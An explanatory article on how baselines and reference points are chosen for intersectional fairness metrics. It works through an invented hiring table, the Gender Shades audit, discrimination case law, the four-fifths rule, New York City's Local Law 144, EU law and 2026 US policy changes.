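# Baselines for intersectional fairness metrics: why few are agreed and how evaluators can construct them

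## What is an intersectional fairness metric, and where does a baseline enter it?

An intersectional fairness metric measures how differently a system treats groups that share several characteristics, such as Black women or disabled men over sixty. The system might be a hiring tool, a credit score, a medical risk model or a program that classifies faces. Auditors and researchers use these metrics to find disparities that checking race or sex alone would miss. Every such metric needs a baseline to compare a group's result against, but there is no agreed baseline in the field.

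Intersectional fairness metrics are a type of group fairness metric, meaning that they compare rates or averages across groups. (Individual fairness instead concerns whether a system treats similar people similarly.) The groups are defined by protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race, sex, age and disability on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. Early work considered one attribute at a time, so a group might be "all males", an example from *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026). An intersectional metric also considers subgroups, which are sets of people who share a value on each of two or more attributes, such as white women older than 60.

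*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) points out that a system can look fair when each attribute is checked separately and still be unfair at the intersections. *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons* (Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan, 2021) gives an extreme example. Equal numbers of Black and white candidates pass, as do equal numbers of men and women, so separate checks on race and sex would show no disparity. But everyone who passes is either a Black man or a white woman.

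### From subgroup rates to a single score

Take an invented firm that receives 1,000 applications and selects 490 people.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| White women | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| Black men | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| All men | 600 | 280 | 46.7% |
| All women | 400 | 210 | 52.5% |
| All white applicants | 700 | 380 | 54.3% |
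| All Black applicants | 300 | 110 | 36.7% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 490 | 49% |

Black women have the lowest selection rate of the four subgroups, but the totals by sex hide this. The firm selects 52.5% of women and 46.7% of men, so judged by sex alone it seems, if anything, to favour women. Three quarters of the women are white, so the overall rate for women (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5) is close to white women's 60%, despite the lower rate among the 100 Black women. The totals by race do show a problem, but they don't show that Black women do ten points worse than Black men. Someone who had only the totals by race and by sex would probably guess that Black women do a little better than Black men, since women do better than men overall.

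Real data can behave in much the same way. Ghosh and colleagues looked at a model that predicts whether law students pass the bar exam, and computed its false negative rate, the share of successful candidates whom it had wrongly marked as failing. The rate was 0.6% for women and 1.7% for men, so women came out ahead. For Black women it was 3.9%, against 1.5% for white men. (Black men fared worst of all, at 6.5%.)

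Turning such a table into a metric takes three steps. The evaluator begins by choosing a base metric, the quantity to compute separately for each subgroup. Three come up constantly:

- Selection rate: the share of a subgroup that gets the favourable decision.
- True positive rate: among people who really do belong in the positive class (the suitable candidates, say), the share whom the system marks as positive.
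- False positive rate: among people who do not belong there, the share whom the system marks as positive anyway.

*APFEx* (2025) defines the first two as fractions. For a subgroup g, the selection rate is the number of predicted positives in g divided by the number of people in g, and the true positive rate is the number of true positives in g divided by the number of actual positives in g. The hiring table shows whom the firm selected but not who could have done the job, so only the selection rate can be calculated from it.

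Evaluators have already made several choices by this point. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) argues that choices about groups, outcomes and populations define the claim before any statistical inference begins. It cites earlier work in which merging groups or excluding records changed the fairness scores even though the predictions stayed the same. There is also no settled way to choose the base metric. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies subgroup metrics to chatbots' answers to multiple-choice questions, says that practitioners have no framework for deciding which metrics are appropriate.

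Next the evaluator measures gaps. A gap is the distance between a subgroup's base metric and a reference point:

gap(g) = base metric of g − reference point

Some evaluators divide instead of subtracting, but *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) subtracts. It calls the reference point a "target" and observes that nearly every definition of group fairness fits this form. The target may be another group's rate, the rate for the whole population or a fixed standard. If the target is the population rate, Black women in the hiring example have a gap of 30 − 49 = −19 percentage points.

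Another option is to use every subgroup as a reference point for every other. With k subgroups there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, which is six in the hiring example and 45 for the ten subgroups that *Beyond Base Metric* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) forms from sex and race in US census data. It is hard to take in 45 gaps at once, so most evaluators take the last step and combine them into a summary score. Monnier and colleagues call the rule for combining them a meta-metric, and find that most published work on intersectional fairness keeps only the worst gap, which in the hiring example is the 30 points between white women and Black women.

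### Two things called a baseline

"Baseline" can mean either the reference point in the subtraction or a reference score for the finished result, and the two are easily confused. The reference point is part of the metric, and there is no gap to report without it. The reference score is outside the metric. It is a value of the whole metric that readers can use to judge whether a result is large, typical or acceptable.

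*Aequitas* (2018), which describes an open toolkit for bias audits, keeps the two apart without calling either a baseline. The user picks a reference group, such as the largest or a historically favoured one, and the toolkit computes every other group's disparity relative to it. Separately, the user sets a tolerance between 0 and 1 that determines how much disparity still counts as fair. A tolerance of 0.8 reproduces the "80% rule" from US employment guidelines, under which a selection rate below four fifths of the advantaged group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. Changing either setting can change the verdict. Black men in the hiring example fall short of 0.8 when compared with white women (40/60 = 0.67) but just reach it when compared with white men (40/50 = 0.80).

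Other papers use "baseline" more loosely. *MIFair* (2026), which proposes a fairness metric based on information theory, uses it for the accuracy of a trivial program that always predicts the most common answer. In *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025), a baseline is a group's starting position, as in "baseline disadvantage". In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022), it is a hypothetical situation in which no patient has received treatment. Health statisticians have been more precise. *Methodological Issues in Measuring Health Disparities* (2005), from the US National Center for Health Statistics, lists selecting a reference point as one of six separate choices in measuring a disparity.

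Suppose the firm reports only that it selects 30% of Black women. This figure doesn't show whether the firm is unfair, because a firm that selected 30% of every subgroup would report the same figure and have no gap. The gap is 19 points if the baseline is the population rate of 49%, 10 points if it is the rate for Black men, and 30 points if it is the rate for white women.

Even if everyone accepts the 19-point gap, the reader doesn't yet know how to interpret it. Only 100 of the applicants were Black women, and part of any gap in a group that size is luck. Other firms hiring for the same job might show gaps of 3 points, or of 25, and the firm's own policy might tolerate 5. The gap expected from luck alone, the gaps at other firms and the policy limit could each serve as a reference score, and they could lead to different conclusions about the 19 points.

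This problem is worse for summary scores than for single gaps, because their units are harder to picture. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) starts from the 80% rule but replaces its fixed cut-off with a sliding scale. Its score, ε, is the smallest number for which the ratio of any two subgroups' chances of any given outcome stays between e^−ε and e^ε. Perfect parity gives ε = 0. In the hiring example, the most unequal ratio is 60/30 = 2, so ε = ln 2, or about 0.69, but the scale doesn't show whether that is alarming or ordinary. The scores in *MIFair* are even less intuitive. On census data, before any correction for bias, the score is 0.0037 under one definition of fairness and 0.0029 under another. The natural use for these figures is to measure how far the score falls once the correction begins, which makes the uncorrected model's score the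 reference.

One candidate baseline is zero, the score when all subgroups are equal. Monnier and colleagues call this equality "a widely accepted fairness benchmark", and it is the fairest outcome under all the summary scores they examine. But a fair system measured on real people will rarely score zero. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for audits of decisions that depend on where people live. Chance alone gives some people in more protected areas the worse outcome, so even a perfectly fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on the population. A threshold tuned in one city may therefore classify fair systems as unfair in another.

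Some recent metrics combine the two comparisons. Wastvedt and colleagues compare a model's score with the scores obtained by randomly shuffling the protected attributes among patients, and let the user add a tolerance. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) tests whether each subgroup differs from the rest of the population and whether the difference is too large to be sampling noise. For Black women in the hiring example, "the rest" means the other 900 applicants, of whom the firm selected 460, or 51.1%. The gap grows from 19 points to 21 only because the reference rate no longer includes Black women.

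### Where the subject came from

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw coined the word "intersectionality" in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989). She argued that Black women's experience of discrimination is more than racism and sexism added together. She compared discrimination to traffic at a road junction, where a person standing in the middle may be hit by a car from one direction or by cars from all of them at once.

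The argument rests on court cases, two of which depended on a baseline. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, decided in 1976, five Black women challenged a layoff based on seniority. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job in the layoff. The court refused to hear a claim on behalf of Black women specifically. It also rejected the claim of past sex discrimination, reasoning that General Motors had hired women for years before 1964, so the seniority system could not prolong a past exclusion of women. But those women were white, and according to Crenshaw, the court had used their employment "as the historical base", which hid the hiring rate of zero for Black women.

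The claim in *Moore v Hughes Helicopter* (1983) failed at a later step. The court let Moore use statistics about Black women only, which left a very small sample. Moore proposed as a reference point that Black women's share of supervisors should equal their share of the employee pool. The court was willing to grant this for the sake of argument, but said that promoting just two Black women would have produced the expected number, and that a shortfall of two was too small to make a case.

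Crenshaw also noticed that courts were using an undeclared reference point, the white male norm. Courts treated Black women as a compound class because they differed from that norm in both race and sex. White men are just as much a compound of race and sex, but courts did not treat their claims as those of a compound class.

Computer scientists adopted the measurable part of intersectionality. Wastvedt and colleagues acknowledge that comparing error rates across subgroups is not in itself an intersectional analysis in the original sense, which concerns the power relations behind those rates.

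The audit that made the idea famous in machine learning was the work of Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. In the spring of 2017 they tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of test faces were mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a new one from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. These were the error rates, in per cent:

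| Program | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A vendor that reported only overall accuracy could have claimed between 88% and 94%, but darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces and more than 60% of the errors.

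The audited programs are long out of date, but their results show how the choice of reference point changes the measured gap. The audit's headline gap of 34.4 points is the difference in error rate between IBM's worst-served subgroup, darker women, and its best-served, lighter men. Measured from IBM's overall error rate, the gap for darker women would be 22.6 points. The best-served subgroup also varies by program. It is lighter men for Microsoft and IBM, but darker men, by a tenth of a point, for Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru called for the gaps to be closed and did not specify an acceptable gap. The differences were so large that they hardly needed a reference score to make their case.

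## Why has neither research nor law settled on a baseline?

With two groups, there is only one gap to measure, so the largest gap and the average gap are the same. In the hiring example, the gap between men and women is 5.8 points whichever sex is the reference point. Gohar and Cheng note that most early research on group fairness stayed close to this simple case.

Four subgroups produce six pairwise comparisons. In the hiring example, three of the gaps are 10 points, two are 20 and one is 30, so the largest gap is 30 points and the average is 16.7, and both figures are correct. The number of pairs, k(k − 1)/2 for k subgroups, grows roughly with the square of the number of subgroups. Researchers who moved from groups to subgroups therefore had to choose how to summarize the gaps, a choice that had hardly existed before, and they chose differently.

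### Subgroups multiply faster than data

Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, estimate how many subgroups a European audit might have to cover. They assume three attributes with two values each (being non-white, being cisgender and having a same-sex orientation), gender with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds, and twelve nationalities or localities:

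2 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 9 × 12 = 2,592 subgroups

They think the number may be too low, since Europe has more than nine ethnic groups and more than twelve nationalities, and they left out age. Some of the 2,592 subgroups would be nearly empty, though, because being non-white is related to ethnic background. Comparing every pair of subgroups would take 3,357,936 comparisons. An audit of a million people would average 386 people per subgroup, and the firm in the hiring example has fewer applicants than there are subgroups.

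The law sets no obvious limit on which combinations of attributes a baseline should cover. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists 17 protected attributes, and Wolters (2024), in *Beyond Silos*, counts 131,036 ways to combine between two and 15 of them. Wolters concedes that more than three or four would seldom matter in a single case, but pairs and triples alone come to 816. The number of groups of people is larger still, because "race and sex" counts as one combination however many races there are.

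Small subgroups make it hard both to measure a gap and to choose a reference point. Himmelreich and colleagues point out that a classifier is either 100% or 0% accurate for a subgroup with one member. An evaluator who compares every group with the best-off one may therefore be using a baseline that a small group reached by chance.

Researchers have found several ways around this, each with its own baseline. In an influential 2018 proposal, Kearns and colleagues measured each subgroup against the population rate and gave small subgroups less weight. Foulds and colleagues compared subgroups with one another and kept even the smallest. Himmelreich and colleagues prefer to ask whether the system performs well enough for each subgroup, regardless of how it performs for the others. Many researchers leave out subgroups that are too small for reliable statistics. Gohar and Cheng object that this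 fails the minorities that fairness measurement is meant to protect. Leaving out small subgroups can also remove the best-off group, against which other gaps would have been measured.

### Authors test their methods on their own metrics

A field with many metrics can still converge if researchers keep testing them against each other on the same data, but this has mostly not happened with intersectional fairness. In a 2023 survey, Gohar and Cheng found that most studies evaluate a method with the same notion of fairness that was built into it. Someone who designs a program to lower a particular score then reports how far that score fell. That comparison requires only the score before the correction, so there is little pressure to find out what would count as a good score elsewhere. Gohar and Cheng also found little evidence of how well the proposed notions work on real data.

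The definitions themselves leave a blank where a reference score would go. According to Himmelreich and colleagues, a system typically counts as fair if

|m(G) − m(·)| < ε for every subgroup G

Here m(G) is the base metric for a subgroup, m(·) is the population rate, and ε is "some small" number that the user supplies. Most of the notions in Gohar and Cheng's survey also leave the user to set a parameter, called α, γ, δ or ε.

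When a paper does suggest a value, it may not match those suggested elsewhere. Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, remark that a score above 1 typically reflects higher disparity on the ratio scale of Foulds and colleagues, where 0 is parity. A score of 1 means that the firm selects one subgroup at 2.7 times the rate of another. On the same scale, the four-fifths rule would set a limit of 0.22. The hiring example scores 0.69, which is well below 1 but about three times the four-fifths limit.

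Published scores can't easily serve as a baseline for new audits because they rarely measure the same thing. Gohar and Cheng list 13 popular datasets with enough information to form subgroups, but the attributes differ from one to the next. Some cover only gender and race, others add age or income, and one records students' alcohol use and relationships. Different attributes can also produce different numbers of subgroups, and the worst gap among four subgroups is hard to compare with the worst gap among forty.

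Researchers can use the same dataset and still measure bias differently. Many test language models on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* cites three studies that keep the benchmark's original bias score and five that define alternatives. It concludes that readers can't tell whether two published results differ because of the models or the formulas.

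Kanubala and Valera's experiment shows how easily rescaling can hide a metric's absolute level. They created five synthetic sets of 10,000 loan decisions, one without bias and the others with different kinds of discrimination, and applied four intersectional metrics to each. All four metrics were near zero on the unbiased data, which the researchers take as confirmation that the metrics don't report bias where there is none. However, they had first rescaled each metric across the five datasets so that its lowest value became 0 and its highest 1. The dataset with the lowest score would therefore have come out at zero whatever its original score. The result shows that the metrics rank unbiased data lowest, but an auditor can't use it to determine what score to expect from a fair lender. When Kanubala and Valera trained a classifier on the unbiased data, some of the metrics gave scores above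 zero even after rescaling.

People also disagree about what a metric should measure, which affects the choice of formula. Himmelreich and colleagues distinguish three ideas that a metric can express: that everyone should get the same, that those in greater need should get more, and that everyone should get enough. Nearly all current metrics express the first. Someone who holds the third needs a minimum standard as a reference point, rather than another subgroup's rate. Kanubala and Valera ask whether a metric should count every disparity between subgroups or only the part that race and sex do not separately explain. People who disagree about these questions would not agree on a baseline even with perfect data.

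### The four-fifths rule

The number researchers borrow most often, 0.8, comes from the 80% rule in US employment law. The rule, also called the four-fifths rule, compares each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which set out how federal agencies will judge employers' hiring tests. Four agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal law on job discrimination. The guidelines were still in effect in June 2026, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

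The rule settles both kinds of baseline at once. The reference point is the best-off group and the reference score is 0.8. In the hiring example the firm selects white women most often, at 60%, so the ratios for the other subgroups are:

- White men: 50/60 = 0.83
- Black men: 40/60 = 0.67
- Black women: 30/60 = 0.50

White men pass, and both Black subgroups fail. If the evaluator measured from white men instead, Black men would just pass, at 0.80, and the firm would not have to select the 16 additional Black men it needs to satisfy the rule as written.

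But this calculation goes further than the guidelines require. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies told employers to compare men with women, and each racial or ethnic group with the group that had the highest selection rate, rather than compare white men, white women, Black men and Black women. They reasoned that a procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, though they added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination. That reasoning fails in cases like the one Ghosh and colleagues constructed, where everyone who passes is either a Black man or a white woman. In the hiring example, the official method finds a problem by race (36.7/54.3 = 0.68) but none by sex (46.7/52.5 = 0.89), and it does not show that Black women do worst.

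Computer scientists have tended to make the rule sound firmer than it is. Gohar and Cheng write that US anti-discrimination law declares an outcome biased when the ratio is below 0.8. Kanubala and Valera's wording, "potentially biased", is more accurate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the statute that the guidelines interpret, contains no ratio. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. A low ratio does not establish a violation, since an employer can still defend the practice as related to the job.

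The Supreme Court has also used a different reference point. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite, while most people in the company's other jobs were white. The court held that the proper comparison was between the people in the jobs at issue and the qualified people in the relevant labour market, not between the two workforces. This comparison and a comparison of selection rates can give opposite answers about the same employer. A firm may select Black and white applicants at equal rates and still employ few Black people if few of them apply.

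### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is unusual in requiring figures for subgroups. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. Employers who use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor examine the tool each year and must publish a summary of the results.

The city's rule tells the auditor what to calculate. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is a category's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected category. Some tools score candidates without selecting anyone. For these the auditor uses the share of each category that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor works out the ratios by sex, then by race or ethnicity, then for combinations of the two. An audit of the hiring example would report this:

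| Category | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| Men | 46.7% | 0.89 |
| White | 54.3% | 1.00 |
| Black | 36.7% | 0.68 |
| White women | 60% | 1.00 |
| White men | 50% | 0.83 |
| Black men | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 30% | 0.50 |

So the city took the reference point from the four-fifths rule but left out the reference score, which means no ratio counts as a failure. An employer could publish the 0.50 ratio for Black women and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though federal, state and city laws against discrimination would still apply.

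The auditor may also leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The summary must then give the reason, the number of applicants in the category and its selection or scoring rate. This is a sensible way to avoid ratios based on a handful of people, but it can change the baseline for everyone else. Suppose that another 18 people apply to the firm, all of them Asian women, and that it selects 16 of them, a rate of 89%. They make up 1.8% of the applicants, so the auditor may either include them or leave them out. If the auditor includes them, they become the reference point, and the ratio falls from 1.00 to 0.67 for white women and from 0.83 to 0.56 for white men. If the auditor leaves them out, the ratios in the table for combinations of race and sex don't change.

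Research lacks a body of published scores, and Local Law 144 has produced few. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The law gives employers considerable discretion over whether their tools fall under it, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. Enforcement has also been limited. The city's consumer and worker protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. In an audit published in December 2025, New York State's comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

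### Comparators in claims on combined grounds

In court, the reference point is often a comparator, a person or group in a similar position who lacks the protected characteristic and was treated better. When a woman claims sex discrimination, the comparator is a man. But when a Black woman claims discrimination as a Black woman, there are at least three possible comparators: a white woman, who differs from her in race; a Black man, who differs in sex; and a white man, who differs in both. In the hiring example, they would give gaps of 30, 10 and 20 points respectively.

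The trial court in *DeGraffenreid*, the layoff case that Crenshaw analysed, avoided the choice. Judge Wangelin (1976) ruled in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* that the plaintiffs might have a case for race discrimination or sex discrimination, "but not a combination of both", a phrase the appeal court quoted in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis*. Each claim then had its own comparator. The sex claim failed because General Motors had hired white women, and the court dismissed the race claim but allowed the plaintiffs to bring it again.

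The judge worried about how many classes the law might have to protect. In a passage reproduced by the Women's History Network, the judge warned of new protected classes "governed only by the mathematical principles of permutation and combination". The 2,592 subgroups raised the same problem almost fifty years later. The worry is fair for a statute that might protect thousands of classes, but it was a weak reason to turn away these plaintiffs, who asked for one class and could point to a hiring rate of zero.

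The appeal court upheld the result in part but said it did not entirely agree with the lower court's reasoning on race and sex. In 1980 another federal appeal court held in *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* that discrimination against Black women can exist even if an employer treats Black men and white women fairly. A US claim on combined grounds can therefore succeed, but the court in *Jefferies* set no general rule for choosing the comparator.

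European law reached a similar point by another route. Wolters observes that EU legislation generally treats each ground of discrimination separately. *Parris v Trinity College Dublin*, decided by the EU's Court of Justice in November 2016, tested this approach. David Parris, a lecturer, belonged to a pension scheme that would pay a survivor's pension only if the member had married or registered a civil partnership before turning 60. Parris turned 60 in 2006 and entered a civil partnership in the United Kingdom in 2009. Ireland did not recognise such partnerships until 2011, so no gay member of his age could have met the condition there.

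The court considered each ground separately. On sexual orientation, the comparator was a heterosexual member who married after 60, who would also have received nothing. On age, EU law lets occupational pension schemes set age limits for their benefits. Neither ground succeeded alone, and the court held that combining them could not create a new category of discrimination. Its adviser, Advocate General Juliane Kokott, had urged it to consider the two together. If the court had compared gay members born before 1951 with heterosexual members of the same age, it would have found that all the heterosexual members had at some point had the chance to qualify and none of the gay members had. Kanubala and Valera cite the case as a clear example of discrimination that appears only in combination.

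The EU's Pay Transparency Directive of 2023 partly addresses this. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write it into national law. It defines intersectional discrimination as discrimination based on sex combined with one or more of the other grounds that EU law protects, such as ethnic origin, disability or age. Under its preamble, courts should consider such combinations at several stages of a case, including when they choose the appropriate comparator. If no real comparator exists, a worker may use other evidence, including statistics or a hypothetical comparator, which is a comparison with how someone else would be treated in the same situation. A hypothetical comparator would help, for example, the only Black woman in a department where everyone else on her grade is also a woman.

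The directive still doesn't identify the right comparator for a Black woman. It applies only to pay, and only to combinations that include sex, so a claim based on age and sexual orientation, like Parris's, falls outside its definition. The directive does set a reference score. An employer that has to report its pay gap must investigate further if the average pay of women and men in the same category of workers differs by 5% or more and it can neither justify the difference nor remove it within six months. But that comparison is by sex alone, and the directive expressly says employers don't have to collect data on any other ground, so their reports won't reveal many intersectional gaps. A report of this type on the hiring example would show women ahead.

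### US policy in late 2026

While the EU has been adding to its rules, the US government has been withdrawing from disparate-impact claims, which gave researchers the four-fifths rule. These claims challenge practices that look neutral but fall more heavily on one group. The Supreme Court recognised them under Title VII in 1971, and Congress wrote them into the statute in 1991. In 2025 President Trump's Executive Order 14281 set out to end the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that the EEOC has since decided to stop investigations based on it. The commission's only Democratic appointee, Kalpana Kotagal, objected that employers increasingly rely on AI tools with biases of their own.

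In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Its argument directly challenges equality as a baseline. It reasons that nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, and that if a gap alone can make an employer liable, the employer will be tempted to adjust results by race, which is itself discrimination. The opinion cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done best, and lost in the Supreme Court.

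Under the opinion, disparate impact would remain only as a way to detect hidden intent. Plaintiffs would have to prove that a specific practice caused the gap and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller one. Employers would need to show only that the practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. An evaluator would then have to determine how large a gap must be before intent becomes the likely explanation, and a ratio of 0.8 was never designed for that purpose. The worry about incentives is serious and applies to any published threshold, but it does not mean that the gaps are harmless or that an employer should not measure them.

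The opinion lacks the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) explains, so it does not change the statute, and workers can still sue under Title VII. It also leaves the guidelines in place, though the EEOC plans to repeal them. The agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, which adds that the repeal would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. The EEOC acknowledges in its regulatory plan that it can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, so the guidelines were always an interpretation that courts could decline to follow.

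In July 2026 the commission proposed another change, which could matter more for measurement. It would abolish all six versions of the report in which employers count their workers by race and sex, from EEO-1 to EEO-6 (EEOC, 2026). Local Law 144 takes its sex, race and ethnicity categories from the EEO-1 form, so if the proposal becomes final, New York's auditors will be using categories from a form that employers no longer file.

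## Which reference points are in use, and whom does each make look disadvantaged?

Research and law offer no agreed rule, so evaluators choose their own reference point. It is usually one of seven: a socially dominant group, the largest group, the best-off group, the unweighted mean of the subgroup rates, the population rate, everyone outside the subgroup, or a fixed standard. The table applies each to the hiring example and gives the gaps in percentage points. The fixed standard is an invented target of 55%.

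| Reference point | Its value | White women | White men | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant group (white men) | 50% | +10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Largest group (also white men) | 50% | +10 | 0 | −10 | −20 |
| Best-off group (white women) | 60% | 0 | −10 | −20 | −30 |
| Unweighted mean | 45% | +15 | +5 | −5 | −15 |
| Population rate | 49% | +11 | +1 | −9 | −19 |
| Everyone outside the subgroup | 44.3% to 51.3% | +15.7 | +1.7 | −11.3 | −21.1 |
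| Fixed standard | 55% | +5 | −5 | −15 | −25 |

Depending on the reference point, an evaluator could report that white men are ahead, level or behind, and each report would be arithmetically correct. Black women and Black men are behind in every row, and white women are behind in none.

The pattern has a simple cause. In every row but one, the evaluator subtracts the same number from all four rates. This moves every gap by the same amount, so it can't change the order of the subgroups or the distance between any two of them. It can only change a subgroup's sign, and only if the subgroup's rate lies between the lowest and the highest reference point on offer. Here the reference points run from 45% to 60%, and white men, at 50%, are in the middle of that range. (The row for everyone outside the subgroup works differently, because each subgroup has its own reference point.)

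The same thing happens in real data. Researchers at the NCHS, the US statistics agency whose six choices came up earlier, compared infant mortality by the mother's race and Hispanic origin, using American births in 2000. The figures are deaths per 1,000 live births, so a positive gap is bad:

| Mother's group | Rate | From non-Hispanic white (5.7) | From best-off group (4.9) | From unweighted mean (7.6) | From population rate (6.9) | From national target (4.5) |
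|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 4.9 | −0.8 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −2.0 | +0.4 |
| Hispanic | 5.6 | −0.1 | +0.7 | −2.0 | −1.3 | +1.1 |
| Non-Hispanic white | 5.7 | 0.0 | +0.8 | −1.9 | −1.2 | +1.2 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 8.3 | +2.6 | +3.4 | +0.7 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Non-Hispanic black | 13.6 | +7.9 | +8.7 | +6.0 | +6.7 | +9.1 |

For the first three groups, which account for 84% of the births, whether a group looks better or worse off depends on the reference point. Hispanic mothers' infants do slightly better than white mothers' infants, better than either kind of average, and worse than the best-off group and the target. No reference point in the table makes the figures for Black or American Indian infants look good, though the American Indian gap ranges from 0.7 to 3.8. The NCHS researchers concluded that no single reference point suits every situation, and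 asked analysts to name the one they use and explain why.

### A dominant group, or simply the largest

Michigan's annual report on health equity in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, compares every other racial group with white patients. The state reasons that white people are not exposed to racial discrimination, so a gap from their rate can indicate the effects of discrimination on health (quoted in *Health Equity Measurement*, 2023, by SHADAC, a health policy research centre at the University of Minnesota). This assumes that the dominant group's rate is roughly what everyone would have if nobody faced discrimination.

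The assumption looks weak when another group does better than the reference group. A reference group's gap from itself is always zero, so it can never look disadvantaged. SHADAC analyzed survey data and found that Black adults in the US received recommended cancer screenings at higher rates than white adults. An evaluator who measured from white adults would find a surplus for Black adults and no problem for white adults, even though a better rate was clearly attainable. In the hiring example, measuring from white men hides that they do ten points worse than white women.

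A broad dominant group also hides differences among its members. White Minnesotans have the state's highest rate of colorectal cancer screening, but SHADAC notes that the rate is significantly lower for white patients born outside the US than for those born in it. An intersectional metric would separate these two groups, but the evaluator must then decide which subgroup is dominant on every attribute at once. The usual choice for race and sex is white men. If the audit also covers age, the evaluator must decide whether 35-year-old or 55-year-old white men are dominant.

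The dominant group's main practical merit as a reference point is its stability. In a comparison by race alone, it is the same group for every measure and every year, and in most of the US it is large enough to have a steady rate. Each added attribute makes the dominant subgroup smaller, which weakens that stability.

Crenshaw objected to courts that treated white men as an undeclared norm, and social scientists have a similar habit. When a regression includes a category such as race, the analyst normally leaves one group out, and each other group's coefficient is its difference from that group. In *Reconsidering the Reference Category*, Johfre and Freese (2021) checked every table with a race or gender variable in recent issues of two leading journals, *American Sociological Review* and *Demography*. Of the 132 tables with a US race variable, 92% used a reference group that included white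 people. Of the 230 with a gender variable, 76% used men. Half of the race tables and about four fifths of the gender tables did not identify the reference group, so Johfre and Freese had to infer it. For example, they assumed that a row labelled "female" compared women with men.

One argument against using the dominant group as the baseline is that it presents that group as normal and everyone else as a deviation. The evidence includes an experiment in which reading that girls are as good as boys at maths increased stereotyping, apparently because the sentence made boys the standard.

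The choice of reference group limits what a reader can work out from a table. The reader can still calculate the gaps between the other groups. If a table measured from white men gives −20 for Black women and −10 for Black men, Black women must be 10 points behind Black men. But, as Johfre and Freese point out, the reader can't calculate that gap's margin of error. Both printed gaps include the sampling error of white men's rate, which is irrelevant to comparing Black women with Black men, and an ordinary table doesn't let the reader remove it. Some groups' figures also take more work to find. In a model that combines race and gender, with white and male as the reference categories, the table gives the figure for white men directly. The figure for white women takes one calculation and the figure for nonwhite women takes two.

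The reply is sound if a fairness auditor publishes the number of people and the rate for every subgroup, because readers can then calculate any gap and its margin of error. It fails if the auditor publishes only a summary score, such as the largest gap from white men, because readers can't calculate the other comparisons from that. The reply also doesn't address the worry about what readers will take as normal, but the evidence for that worry is indirect because the experiment tested a sentence about maths, not a table of results.

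Some analysts use the largest group as the reference point so that they don't have to judge social position. According to the NCHS, the largest group usually has the most stable rate, but other groups often do better. Johfre and Freese object that this choice confuses what is common with what is normal.

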